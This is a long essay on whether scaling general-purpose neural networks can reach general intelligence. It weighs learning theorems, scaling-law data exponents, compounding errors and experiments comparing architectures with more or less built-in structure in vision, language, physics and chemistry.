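A theorem about learning can cover every system of a given kind, including ones nobody has built yet, whereas test scores describe only existing systems. So a theorem could in principle settle whether general-purpose networks can reach general intelligence. People on both sides of the scaling debate cite such theorems. Each one depends on assumptions about the data or the learner, and most of the disagreement is about whether those assumptions fit the real world.

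### No free lunch

Supporters of built-in structure often cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert published in 1996. Suppose a learner has to sort objects into two classes after seeing the correct labels for some of them. Wolpert proved that every learner's accuracy on the remaining objects averages 50% if every possible way of labelling them is given equal weight.

A case with four objects shows why. The learner is given three labels, all "yes". The fourth could be "yes" or "no", and the average counts both possibilities equally, so a learner that predicts "yes" does no better than one that predicts "no". More data wouldn't help, because for every labelling in which a pattern continues, there is another in which it stops at the next object.

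*Achieving AGI Intelligently*, a blog post that argues for structure over scale, takes the no free lunch theorem to mean that every model has a limited domain. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that the theorem should play no part in deciding how to build models, because its average consists almost entirely of random noise. They measure randomness with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the data. A very short program can output a million alternating zeros and ones, but a million coin flips almost certainly have no program much shorter than the list of flips. At most one random string in 512 can be shortened by ten bits or more, and that limit halves with each further bit. Real datasets can be compressed a great deal, so they belong to a tiny and unusual fraction of the possibilities that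 Wolpert averaged over.

For learning to work, the learner also has to prefer simple patterns. Goldblum and colleagues tested this with number sequences generated by short arithmetic formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15, where each term is its position i (counting from zero) multiplied by i + 2. The probability GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of its shortest formula. The largest version of GPT-3 favoured simple sequences more than the small versions did. Even untrained GPT-2 networks with random parameters produced simple repeating sequences of zeros and ones far more often than chance would.

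A transformer therefore has a useful inductive bias that nobody deliberately built in. This is a good answer to the claim that the no-free-lunch theorems make specialised structure necessary. But the experiments used very short sequences and formulas with three operations, so they don't show that the same bias is strong enough to pick out the right explanation of cause and effect or of human behaviour.

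### What a network can represent and what training can find

Defenders of general-purpose networks often cite the universal approximation theorem, first proved in the late 1980s. It shows that for any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs, and any margin of error above zero, some network with a single hidden layer stays within that margin over the whole range. If a person's behaviour is such a function of what they have perceived, some network can approximate it as closely as desired.

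This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because a big enough table of values has the same property. Like Block's table of conversations, the network might have to be larger than the universe. The theorem also puts no limit on errors outside the chosen range, and it doesn't provide a way to find the right parameters or to work out how much data that would take.

Finding parameters that fit the data can be very hard. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) describes a result by Blum and Rivest about a network with just two hidden units and one output unit, each of which is either on or off. They proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any choice of parameters makes the network classify every example in a given labelled set correctly. This means that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as the problem grows, and most computer scientists think none exists.

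Their theorem concerns the worst case, but in practice developers who train networks with billions of parameters usually manage to fit the training data. In a 2016 experiment that Goldblum and colleagues cite, a convolutional network even fitted photographs with random labels. Because the labels were random, the network can't have learned anything that would help it label a new photograph. The harder question is whether the function that training finds also works on new cases.

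Goldblum and colleagues point out that transformers are also limited because they spend a bounded amount of computation on each input. As a result, a transformer can't carry out many short programs that would generalise well, and may learn a shortcut instead. Writing out intermediate steps gives it more computation, but its context length is still finite, so it lacks the unlimited memory of an ideal computer, as do laptops and people.

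### The claim that learning human behaviour is intractable

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* to have a theorem about new cases, and about human behaviour in particular. They write that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable", and conclude that any AI system built in the short run can be at best a decoy.

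*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) restates a proof by van Rooij and colleagues before criticising it. In the proof, an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, can sample data pairs, each consisting of a situation and what a person did in it. She must find a program, within a set length, that responds to new situations as a person might. The program only has to do this slightly more often than random choice would. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that if even this is intractable under ideal conditions, real AI development must be at least as hard.

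Their proof connects Ingenia's task to a problem that theorists already know to be hard. In that problem, the solver is given a source of labelled examples and a guarantee that either a short program predicts the labels perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The solver must work out which is true. If Ingenia had an efficient method that always succeeded, anyone could run it on the source and check whether the resulting program beat chance. If it did, the first case would be true, and otherwise the second. The method would therefore solve the hard problem efficiently, so if that problem has no efficient solution, no such method exists.

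Guerzhoy objects that the word "always" changes the problem. Ingenia needed a method for learning human behaviour, but the mystery source can be anything that a computer can sample efficiently, including a cryptographic scrambler. A method could work well on people and still fail on scramblers. The proof works only if Ingenia's method succeeds on every such source, which is far more than human-like AI requires. Theorists have known since the 1980s that no efficient method can learn every such function.

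The proof would also rule out things that computers already do. Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that networks learned to classify years ago, and the mathematics doesn't change. The proof would work equally well for telling whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the midpoint, which is trivial to learn.

A 2024 Neerlandistiek report of a talk by van Rooij describes the theorem as holding "without additional assumptions on the class of models". This is a large qualification, since every real learner makes some assumptions.

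Someone could try to repair the proof by showing that some human behaviour is unlearnable. People can follow algorithms, and the results of some algorithms are as hard to predict from examples as the output of a cipher. Guerzhoy replies that people have little working memory and usually do long calculations on paper, so the learning problem may become easier if the data include the written steps. Removing the steps may make the problem artificial, like asking a learner to predict messages in a code whose key it never sees. Guerzhoy also argues that there is probably a computer program for the complicated algorithms that people do follow, which the learner could have read.

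Guerzhoy's objection defeats the proof as published. It doesn't establish that human behaviour is learnable, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim that it does. Children are better evidence of that, because they learn to behave like people, and from much less text than a language model is trained on. But children start with whatever structure evolution supplied, so they don't show that a learner with little built-in structure could do the same.

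### How a built-in assumption saves data

A symmetry is a change to the input that doesn't change the right answer, such as moving a cat to another part of a photograph when the task is to recognize cats. Models with a symmetry built in need fewer examples to learn the task.

An alarm has five switches, each on or off, and rings for some of the 32 possible settings. A learner that assumes nothing about the rule has to see all 32 to be certain of it. A learner that knows the rule depends only on how many switches are on needs just six well-chosen examples, one for each number from zero to five. With 20 switches, the first learner needs 1,048,576 examples and the second needs 21.

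Now suppose the assumption is false, and the five-switch alarm rings whenever the first switch is on. The second learner has to give the same answer for every setting with two switches on. The first switch is on in four of those ten settings, so its best answer is "silent", which is wrong four times. Over all 32 settings, it can get at most 22 right, or 69%, however much data it has. The learner with no assumptions gets the settings it has seen right and guesses the others, so its average accuracy reaches 69% after 12 examples and 100% after 32.

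So a false assumption may do little harm when data is scarce but hold the learner back when data is plentiful. Sutton described this pattern in the history of AI.

Built-in assumptions can be less rigid. A third learner could start by assuming that only the number of switches turned on matters, then drop the assumption if it found two settings with the same number on but different results. It would learn quickly if the symmetry were real and still get the right rule if it weren't. Goldblum and colleagues recommend this kind of soft bias. They combined GoogLeNet, a fairly small convolutional network that does well with little data, and a vision transformer that does better with more. They penalized the combination for relying on the transformer, so it used the transformer only when the data justified it. It worked well on both small and large sets of images.

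In another experiment, they gave a convolutional network data that plainly violated its assumptions. They turned each row of a table, such as a set of records for predicting flight delays, into a small picture with one pixel per column. Neighbouring pixels had no special connection, but the network still predicted well. Goldblum and colleagues attribute nearly all of this to its bias towards simple solutions. Unlike the learner with the switches, the network was flexible enough to represent the right answer despite its assumptions.

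Designers might not have to choose the structure themselves. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that designers could compare 100 million models on 20,000 test examples, pick the best, and still be 99% sure that its measured error was within 3.4 percentage points of its true error. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of models, but designers would still have to train all 100 million.

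Built-in structure helps less with language than in the alarm example, because exact symmetries are hard to find in language. Changing the order of words often changes the meaning, and replacing a word with a near-synonym may too. A designer who wants a model to learn from less text therefore has to rely on looser assumptions, which save less data or are sometimes wrong.

### What lower loss costs in data

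Halving the scaling law's data term, B/D^β, takes 2^(1/β) times as much data, so the amount needed depends heavily on the exponent β. Hoffmann and colleagues published a value of 0.28. Besiroglu and colleagues found the unrounded value, 0.2849, in the source file of Hoffmann's paper, and their own refit gave 0.3658 (standard error 0.02). *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) has a third estimate, about 0.353, for C4, a collection of web text.

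| Exponent | Value | Data needed to halve the term | Data needed to cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published in 2022 | 0.28 | 12 times | 3,700 times |
| Same fit, unrounded | 0.285 | 11 times | 3,200 times |
| Web text, 2023 | 0.353 | 7.1 times | 680 times |
| Refit, 2024 | 0.366 | 6.7 times | 540 times |
| Theoretical limit | 0.5 | 4 times | 100 times |

The refit is the better guide. The original fit implied that Chinchilla should have trained on about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted the other two methods in the same paper. The refit implies about 20, which matches those methods and how DeepMind trained the model. The last row of the table comes from the theory of gradient-based training, which led Hoffmann and colleagues to expect an exponent no higher than 0.5. They wrote that researchers should try to raise the exponent with future models and training methods. The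 measured exponents therefore describe particular learners and texts, and a better learner could need less data.

Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and under the refit, the data term in its loss was about 0.075. Halving that term would take about 9 trillion tokens, halving it again about 60 trillion, and halving it a third time about 400 trillion. Each halving would reduce the loss by half as much as the one before, from 0.038 to 0.019 to 0.009.

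These amounts are large compared with the text that developers had. The proportions that Hoffmann and colleagues report imply that DeepMind's whole collection of web pages, books, news and code held about 2.4 trillion tokens. DeepMind trained Chinchilla on just over half that amount, but still used Wikipedia more than three times.

Patel (2023), in *Will scaling work?*, presents the case for a data shortage through a debate between an invented sceptic and believer. By what the sceptic admits is a rough estimate, a model able to write a scientific paper would take 10³⁵ operations to train and need 100,000 times more data than seemed to exist. At 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of that size would use about 6 × 10¹⁷ tokens, so the sceptic's figures imply a usable stock of about 6 trillion tokens.

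A broader definition of text would make the stock far larger. If five billion people had each typed 100 words a day for 20 years, which is a generous assumption, they would have produced roughly 5,000 trillion tokens, most of them in private messages that no developer could collect. By the refit, training on all of it would halve Chinchilla's data term only about four times, but that would bring the term below 0.005. Whether a shortage of text prevents general intelligence therefore depends on how much ability models gain from the last few hundredths of reduction in loss.

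The sceptic's estimate also extrapolates to more than 100 billion times Chinchilla's computation. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to smaller training runs and used it to predict the results of larger ones. Predictions got worse as the gap in computation grew, and the gap in the main test was only 50 times. The formula is more reliable for deciding how to divide a computing budget between parameters and data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) finds that the recommended division still holds despite errors in the original analysis. The best ratio of tokens to parameters hardly changes with the size of the budget because α and β are nearly equal.

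Like Bennett, *Achieving AGI Intelligently* accepts that scale would be enough in principle, but argues for structure because data and energy are limited. Its main example is astronomy. A table of planetary positions needs an entry for every moment, while Kepler's ellipses replace the table with a few numbers per planet, and Newton's laws explain even more with less. It concedes that some tasks can be compressed further than others. Planetary motion has a short formula, but much of biology may not, and general-purpose networks suit that kind of task well. Structure saves data only on tasks that can be compressed, and nobody knows what share of human abilities can be compressed as far as planetary motion.

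### Data that models produce themselves

The believer in Patel's debate replies that developers won't depend on human text. A model can attempt a problem many times, and reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, can make successful attempts more likely. If a model solves one hard programming problem in a hundred, a hundred attempts will on average produce one working solution to learn from. After training on such successes, it might solve ten in a hundred, then ninety, and then move on to longer problems.

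To learn from its own output, a model needs a reliable way of checking answers. In Go, the rules determine who has won, so a program can play itself millions of times without any human games. Tests can check a computer program, and software can check a formal proof. A model that only copies its own output learns nothing new about the world, but a checker adds up to one bit of information with each verdict of right or wrong. That is much less information than a page of text contains, but it is about the skill the developer wants to improve.

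The method also needs a model that already succeeds occasionally. If the model succeeds only once in a billion attempts, the checker will almost never have anything to reward. Practice therefore builds on what pretraining supplied. Patel's sceptic argues that it only brings out abilities the model already had, and said in 2023 that nobody had shown otherwise. Reasoning models have since improved on ARC, which makes this view harder to maintain, though several things about those models changed at once.

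For many human abilities, such as giving good advice to a grieving friend, no program can reliably judge the result. Models can be used to judge their own work, since judging is often easier than producing, but a model will approve mistakes that come from misconceptions it shares. Practice on tasks that a program can check can therefore greatly extend the supply of data in mathematics, programming and games, but much less in matters where the only standard is what people think.

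Believers in scaling also question the comparison with children, because the human genome encodes, in compressed form, the results of hundreds of millions of years of evolution. If that is right, people need few examples partly because they start with a lot of built-in structure. The amount of data that models use would then count less against them, but this gives little reason to think that built-in structure is unnecessary.

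### Compounding errors

Yann LeCun, who helped develop convolutional networks, has made an influential argument that more data wouldn't be enough anyway. A language model writes one token at a time. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, the probability that an answer of n tokens stays correct is

success = (1 − e)^n

which falls exponentially as the answer gets longer.

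| Error rate per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically zero |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't set a fixed limit on length. Cutting the error rate to a tenth lets the model write ten times as much with nearly the same chance of success. If training keeps lowering the error rate, the length the model can manage keeps growing, so the formula doesn't imply a barrier at any particular length.

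The formula also assumes that errors are independent. A model might instead misunderstand one question in ten, get 10% of the tokens in that answer wrong, and make no errors on the other nine. Its average error rate would be 1% per token, so the formula would predict that it almost never completes a 1,000-token answer correctly, but it would do so on 90% of questions. Real errors probably cluster to some degree, since most tokens in a sentence are easy and a few decide whether the answer is right.

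The assumption that no error can be corrected matters even more. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of going off course at each step, but once off course has a 10% chance of recovering at each step. In the long run it is on course 0.10/(0.10 + 0.01), or 91%, of the time, whether it has written 1,000 tokens or a million. People also make many mistakes in long proofs and large programs, and finish them by going back to correct the errors. If they could never go back, they too would fail according to LeCun's formula.

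A language model can in effect go back, by writing that an earlier step was wrong and trying again. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, generally do better on hard problems than models that answer at once. If every extra token carried an independent risk of an uncorrectable error, we would expect the extra steps to do harm. But splitting a problem into more steps also makes each step easier, so this comparison doesn't cleanly measure how often models recover from errors.

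Outside checks also help. If a model produces a correct 100-token program 37% of the time, ten independent attempts will include at least one correct program about 99% of the time, and tests can identify it. But if the failures share a cause, such as a misreading of the task, the attempts aren't independent and all ten may fail in the same way. Some actions, such as sending a message or deleting the only copy of a file, can't be undone, so catching the error at the next step is too late. LeCun's formula is close to correct for work of that kind.

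## Comparisons of networks with more and less built-in structure

Building a true assumption into a network reduces the data it needs, while a false one eventually limits how well it learns. Most assumptions that designers build in are only partly true. For example, neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually belong together, but not always. Researchers test whether such an assumption still helps when data and computation are plentiful by comparing networks trained with and without it.

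### A head start or a better exponent

The most informative comparison trains both kinds of network at several sizes, with equal computation at each size. Error often follows a power law over the range that researchers can test:

L = F / C^γ

L is the error, C is the computation used in training, F sets the general level of error, and γ sets how fast error falls as computation grows. If structure lowers F but leaves γ unchanged, the structured network's error stays at the same fraction of the other network's. If structure raises γ, its advantage grows as computation increases. If it lowers both, the structured network has lower error at first but higher error once computation is large enough.

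The figures below are invented. The less structured network has an exponent of 0.25, and its error in the smallest run is set to 100. The structured networks have exponents of 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30.

| Computation | Less structure | Structured, shrinking lead | Structured, constant head start | Structured, growing lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 17.8 | 12.6 | 8.9 | 6.3 |
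| 1 million | 3.2 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 1 billion | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.28 | 0.10 |

The three structured networks look the same in an experiment at the smallest size. If a structured network's advantage is constant, the less structured network always needs 16 times as much computation to match it. If the advantage grows, the less structured network needs 16 times as much at first and about 1,000 times as much by the last row.

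Real comparisons are harder to interpret, because one network may be better tuned than the other, and networks that do the same number of operations can take very different amounts of time to run.

### Photographs

The best-known case of a shrinking lead comes from *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, which introduced the vision transformer. It compared transformers with ResNets, then the standard convolutional networks, after pretraining on 1.3 million, 14 million or 303 million images. ResNets did better with the smallest set and transformers with the largest. On random subsets of the largest set, a small transformer did much worse than a ResNet that used similar computation when both were trained on 9 million images, but better with 90 million or more. With all 303 million, transformers needed a quarter to a half as much computation as ResNets to reach the same accuracy. Hybrids that put a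 convolutional network in front of a transformer did slightly better than pure transformers at small model sizes, but not at larger ones.

Later convolutional networks did much better, which weakened what had looked like strong support for removing structure. *CoAtNet* (2021) combined convolution with attention and pretrained on about 3 billion images. Its largest version reached 90.88% accuracy on ImageNet's photographs, while the largest vision transformer had reached 90.45% with 1.5 times the computation. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) modernised a purely convolutional design, which then matched or beat Swin transformers of similar size. But Swin transformers limit attention to local windows, so this comparison was between two kinds of built-in locality.

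In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), Smith, Brock and colleagues made the largest-scale comparison. They trained convolutional networks called NFNets on about 4 billion labelled images, each using between 400 and 110,000 core hours on Google's TPU-v4 chips. Error on unseen images fell with computation along a power law, as it does for transformers. They compared their best network with published transformers by estimating how long each transformer would have taken to train on the same chips.

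| Network | Kind | TPU-v4 core hours | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 110,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 120,000 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 130,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 280,000 | 90.45% |

The transformers' advantage of two to four times had disappeared. Smith and colleagues point out that many earlier papers had compared transformers with weak convolutional networks, usually the original ResNet. Their own comparison is also imperfect, because the transformers came from other teams and had trained on a smaller collection, and the NFNets were designed to run well on these chips. The scores are so close that the test may no longer separate good networks from slightly better ones. Still, the result makes it hard to attribute the ResNets' worse performance in 2020 to convolution. For naming objects in photographs, built-in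 locality seems to help when data is scarce and to make little difference when there are billions of images.

A plain multilayer network has even less built-in structure than a vision transformer. It takes in all the pixels as one list, and would learn just as well if the pixels of every image were shuffled in the same way. In *Scaling MLPs*, Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann (2023) trained such networks on ImageNet alone and got at most 31.7% accuracy, compared with 69.7% for a small ResNet. They then pretrained a network for 800 passes through about 12 million images and fine-tuned it on several tests. It scored 94.2% on CIFAR-10, a test with ten kinds of object, slightly ahead of the ResNet's 93.2%. On ImageNet it reached only 43.3%, or 51.5% when it was given several altered copies of each test image.

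The plain network had the advantage of pretraining, which the ResNet lacked, but the disadvantage of seeing images shrunk to 64 pixels square. Its success also depended on data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of each image, such as mirrored or cropped ones. When a smaller version was pretrained without augmentation, its ImageNet score fell from 38.7% to 15.2%. Mirroring and cropping teach a network that an object stays the same when it faces the other way or moves across the frame, so people still supplied this knowledge, but through the data instead of the architecture.

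### Medical scans and the visual brain

How long built-in structure helps also depends on the task. In *nnFoundation*, Harsy, Wald and colleagues (2026) pretrained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on 2.1 million three-dimensional medical scans and tested them on many tasks. The convolutional network was better at segmentation, marking which points in a scan belong to an organ or a tumour. Over 34 datasets, its overlap with the correct regions was 1.9 points higher than that of a strong convolutional system trained from scratch for each dataset. No other pretrained model in the comparison beat that system. The transformer was better at classifying whole scans, finding similar ones and writing reports, although its lead over the best rival models in classification was within the margin of error.

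Harsy and colleagues conclude that large-scale pretraining accentuates the different strengths of the two designs. But they tested the final models at only one scale, so the convolutional network's lead in segmentation could still shrink with more data. The two million scans are far fewer than the billions of photographs in other studies, but the amounts of data are hard to compare because each block of scan that the networks trained on has about 140 times as many points as a 224-pixel photograph.

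Built-in structure also gives networks an early lead in how closely their internal activity matches recordings from the visual areas of primate brains. According to *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024), convolutional networks match these recordings fairly well even before training. Less structured networks need more data to match them equally well, but training on large datasets eventually reduces the differences.

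### Language at different sizes

Language has no obvious counterpart to the grid of pixels, so designers have tried many ways of passing information between words. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) pretrained more than 100 models of ten designs, with about 15 million to 40 billion parameters, on the same web text, then fine-tuned them on language tasks. The table shows the pretraining loss of four of the designs at two sizes, and their scores on SuperGLUE, a set of reading and reasoning tasks.

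| Design | Loss, 60–79 million parameters | Loss, 2.2–2.9 billion | SuperGLUE, small | SuperGLUE, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 2.02 | 1.49 | 65.3 | 81.5 |
| Evolved Transformer | 2.04 | 1.55 | 66.2 | 78.3 |
| Lightweight convolution | 2.10 | 1.75 | 59.9 | 64.1 |
| MLP-Mixer | 2.15 | 1.61 | 55.1 | 58.9 |

The standard transformer gained the most from growing, though it wasn't always the best design at a given size. The Evolved Transformer, a product of automated search that combines attention with convolution, scored slightly higher on SuperGLUE at the small size but three points lower at the large one. Lightweight convolution, which assumes that the useful information is nearby, was close to the standard transformer in loss at first but fell far behind as the models grew. The standard transformer had the steepest slope of all the designs in lines fitted to performance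 against computation, at 0.54 compared with 0.32 for lightweight convolution.

In the part of the model that processes the input, the MLP-Mixer replaces attention with a learned but fixed way of mixing positions. Its largest version had the same loss (1.61) as a transformer with 738 million parameters but scored 19 points lower on SuperGLUE. This is a clear exception to the later finding that models with the same loss have the same abilities whatever their architecture. Tay and colleagues suggest that SuperGLUE tasks often require comparing two passages in the input, which attention does easily and convolutions are not equipped to do. Attention's assumption that any two parts of the input may be relevant to each other is therefore built-in structure that remained useful as models grew.

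These results are from 2022. Every model trained for the same number of steps, so the larger ones probably had too little data for their size. The largest version of one design also used settings that the researchers considered poor. More importantly, none of the ten designs had a built-in grammar, set of concepts or causal graph. The experiment shows that several changes to how a transformer mixes information made it scale worse, but it gives little evidence about whether richer built-in knowledge of language or the world would help.

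### Learning from as much text as a child

If built-in structure matters most when data is scarce, its effect on language should be clearest in models that learn from about as many words as a child hears. *Call for Papers* (Warstadt, Choshen and colleagues, 2023) announced the BabyLM challenge, a competition to train such models. Entrants could use only 10 million words in one main track and 100 million in the other, from texts chosen to resemble what children hear and read. They could change the architecture, training objective or order of the material. A child who heard 20,000 words a day would hear 100 million in under 14 years, whereas Chinchilla trained on roughly 10,000 times as many words.

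The scaling law gives only a rough idea of how difficult this is, because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula to runs with at least 5 billion tokens. By the corrected formula, limited data would add about 2.2 to the loss of a model trained on 100 million words, about 30 times what it adds to Chinchilla's.

The best entries did much better than this suggests. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that the winners beat both the organisers' baseline models and Llama 2, a large Meta model trained on vastly more text, on tests of grammar and language understanding. This is good evidence that models can learn those skills from much less text than usual. It is not evidence that a child's share of text would be enough for the broad knowledge people expect from a chatbot, since many facts about history or chemistry would be missing from it.

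The competition provides less evidence about whether built-in structure caused the improvement. Entrants could change several things at once, and nobody scaled up the winning methods alongside standard ones with equal computation. A method that is better at 100 million words may lose its advantage at 100 billion, as convolution did in vision. A method that learns faster from every sentence might keep its advantage. The two could look the same at a single size, like the three structured networks in the invented example.

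### Colliding objects

Physics provides better tests because the symmetries are exact. Rotating a scene of colliding blocks, together with the direction of gravity, rotates the outcome in the same way. An equivariant network has this rule built in, so rotating its input rotates its output to match, while an ordinary network has to learn the rule from examples.

*Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) compared a standard transformer with an equivariant one at predicting where three to ten simulated objects would be a moment later. Computation ranged from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ operations, with practically unlimited data. The fitted curves for error as a function of computation, C, were 1.03/C^0.268 for the standard transformer and 0.14/C^0.236 for the equivariant one. The exponents are compatible within their margins of error, so the equivariant network's advantage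 appears to be a constant factor. It had about half the error throughout, and the standard transformer would need roughly 13 times the computation to match it.

The central estimates nevertheless allow for a slowly shrinking lead. By these estimates, the standard transformer's error was 2.3 times the other network's at the low end of the range and 1.8 times at the high end. If the curves continued unchanged, they would cross at around 10²⁷ operations. The margins of error are far too wide to trust this prediction, but they also don't justify assuming that the lead is permanent. The largest runs were about a million times smaller than those of the largest language models of the time.

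Brehmer and colleagues then fixed the computation at 10¹⁸ operations and varied the amount of distinct data from 2 million to 200 billion tokens, each a small triangle of an object's surface. The equivariant network's lead was much larger when there was little data. But when they trained the standard transformer on randomly rotated copies, it became just as data-efficient if it went over the data thousands of times. Augmenting the data this way can therefore replace built-in symmetry when data is the limit. The equivariant network still kept its advantage in computation, because the standard transformer has to use computation to learn from each rotated copy.

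Two details make the advantage less clear-cut. Networks with the same theoretical number of operations could differ in training time by up to a factor of ten, and the equivariant network used the hardware less efficiently. That could cancel most of a 13-fold saving until someone writes better software for it. The standard transformer also had a good deal of built-in structure. Both networks treated objects as rigid and ignored the order in which the surfaces were listed, so the experiment measured the value of adding one more assumption to several others.

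### Forces between atoms

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found that built-in structure can change the scaling exponent itself. A force field predicts a molecule's energy and the force on each atom, which chemists use to simulate how the molecule moves. If the molecule rotates, the forces must rotate with it. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained four kinds of network on up to 34 million examples, containing about 920 million atoms. The networks ranged from about a million parameters to the largest that would fit on one 40-gigabyte graphics chip.

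| Network | How it handles geometry | Exponent γ | Computation needed to halve error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | Relative positions, no built-in symmetry | 0.142 | 130 times |
| EGNN | Vectors that rotate with the molecule | 0.173 | 55 times |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.255 | 15 times |
| eSEN | More complex geometric quantities that also rotate correctly | 0.403 | 5.6 times |

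By these fits, the unconstrained network's error is 1.3 times eSEN's at 10¹⁵ operations and 4.4 times at 10¹⁷. The order was the same when the researchers measured hours on identical chips instead of operations, so slow software does not reverse the result. eSEN also did better when they let it use more complex geometric quantities, so the effect appears within one design as well as between designs.

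Training a network to respect the symmetry did not work as well as building it in. When Ngo and Ravanbakhsh added a penalty for mishandling rotated molecules, the unconstrained network's exponent stayed at about 0.14, and training took six times as much computation because each example had five rotated copies. In another experiment, they used only 1% of the data, repeated 100 times. Augmentation prevented overfitting and restored the original curve, but eSEN's lead still grew with computation.

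These are the strongest results for built-in structure in any of the comparisons, but symmetry alone may not explain them. Going from no symmetry to the simplest symmetric network raised the exponent only from 0.142 to 0.173. Most of the improvement came with the last two networks, which also build in richer descriptions of how atoms are arranged. The unconstrained network may also have been a weak baseline. It got worse with extra layers, and Ngo and Ravanbakhsh left out standard transformers because they had trouble training them stably. In vision, an advantage that many had credited to the architecture disappeared when the competing network was better designed, and the same could happen here.

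Brehmer and colleagues might also have found only a head start because their unstructured network, a standard transformer, was a stronger baseline. The tasks also differ. Forces between atoms mostly change smoothly with position, while collisions are sudden and hard to predict even for a network that handles rotation perfectly.

### Proteins

Designers of protein models have moved both toward and away from built-in structure. Brehmer and colleagues note that the developers of AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins and other molecules, found no benefit from equivariant architectures and used data augmentation instead. That choice is striking because the problem has exact rotational symmetry, but it concerned only one system and doesn't show how the two designs compare as computation grows.

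*The Illusion of Replacement* describes protein models that learned from amino-acid sequences alone and proved insufficient until researchers gave them information about three-dimensional shape. One of them, SaProt, adds tokens that describe the protein's local shape. Researchers can therefore remove an assumption from a model's architecture while adding structure to its input, so a claim that a model "has no built-in geometry" needs to cover both the architecture and the input.

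### When structure keeps paying

Built-in structure stays useful longest where the assumption behind it is exactly true, small errors matter, and the network would otherwise have to use computation to learn it. Force fields fit this description best. Naming objects in photographs fits it poorly, because locality is only approximately true and approximate positions are often enough. Segmentation falls in between, because it uses similar images but requires precise positions.

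The force-field results show that the right built-in structure can help a great deal, but nobody has an assumption for general intelligence as reliable as the rotational symmetry of molecules. Objects, causes and other minds are plausible things to build in, and a mind that had to learn about all three from nothing would certainly start at a disadvantage. But objects can melt or merge, causes can be a matter of degree, and people disagree about how to describe either. If a designer builds in a slightly wrong version, the network's lead over less structured ones may shrink rather than grow.

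A general-purpose model may also be able to rely on outside tools for structure instead of having it built in. *The Illusion of Replacement* reports that when researchers gave a language model the same graph in different written forms, its accuracy varied by 4.8 to 61.8 percentage points, depending on the task, though the correct answers stayed the same. A specialised graph network doesn't have this problem. The review also finds that language models often work best when they direct specialised tools. A system that calls such tools when needed could solve symmetric problems without having the symmetry in its own network, which would weaken the case for building it in. But this works only for problems that a person or the model can already structure.

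Ten language model designs failed to scale better than the transformer, but this is weak evidence that no better structure exists, because researchers have tried few of the possibilities at large sizes. Choosing among the rest with small experiments is risky. The Evolved Transformer, found by an automated search, looked promising in small models but lost its lead in larger ones. Researchers would have to test a new structure for general intelligence at several sizes, and the tests become more expensive as the models approach the size of the leading language models.

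## What structure models acquire in training

A trained network can have structure that its designers left out. A vision transformer learns from data which image patches are neighbours, and it might learn about objects in the same way. If ordinary training can produce objects, variables and working models of a situation, leaving them out of the design is no obstacle to general intelligence. If it produces only rough substitutes that fail on unfamiliar problems, the case for building structure in is stronger. Researchers can investigate this by reading and changing the numbers inside a trained network, but it is hard to work out what those numbers mean.

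### Probes and interventions

A network's activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular input. To find out whether they contain some fact, such as whether a square on a game board holds a black disc, researchers usually train a probe:

1. They run the network on many inputs for which they know the answer, and record the activations in one layer.
2. They train a small classifier, the probe, to predict the answer from those activations alone, without changing the network's parameters.
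3. They test the probe on new inputs and compare its accuracy with that of a probe trained on a network with random parameters.

A linear probe, the simplest kind, computes a weighted sum of the activations for each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest sum. A nonlinear probe is a small neural network and can decode more complicated representations.

A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the fact. The probe may have computed the fact itself. If the activations only listed the moves so far, a powerful enough probe could work out the board from them, even if the network had never done so. The comparison with a random network helps to rule this out. But a network may also contain a fact that doesn't affect its output.

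To test whether the network uses the fact, researchers change the activations to represent something else, such as a white disc instead of a black one, then run the remaining layers as usual and check whether the output changes as it should. They can also copy activations from a run on one input into a run on another, or disable part of the network and see what it can no longer do.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

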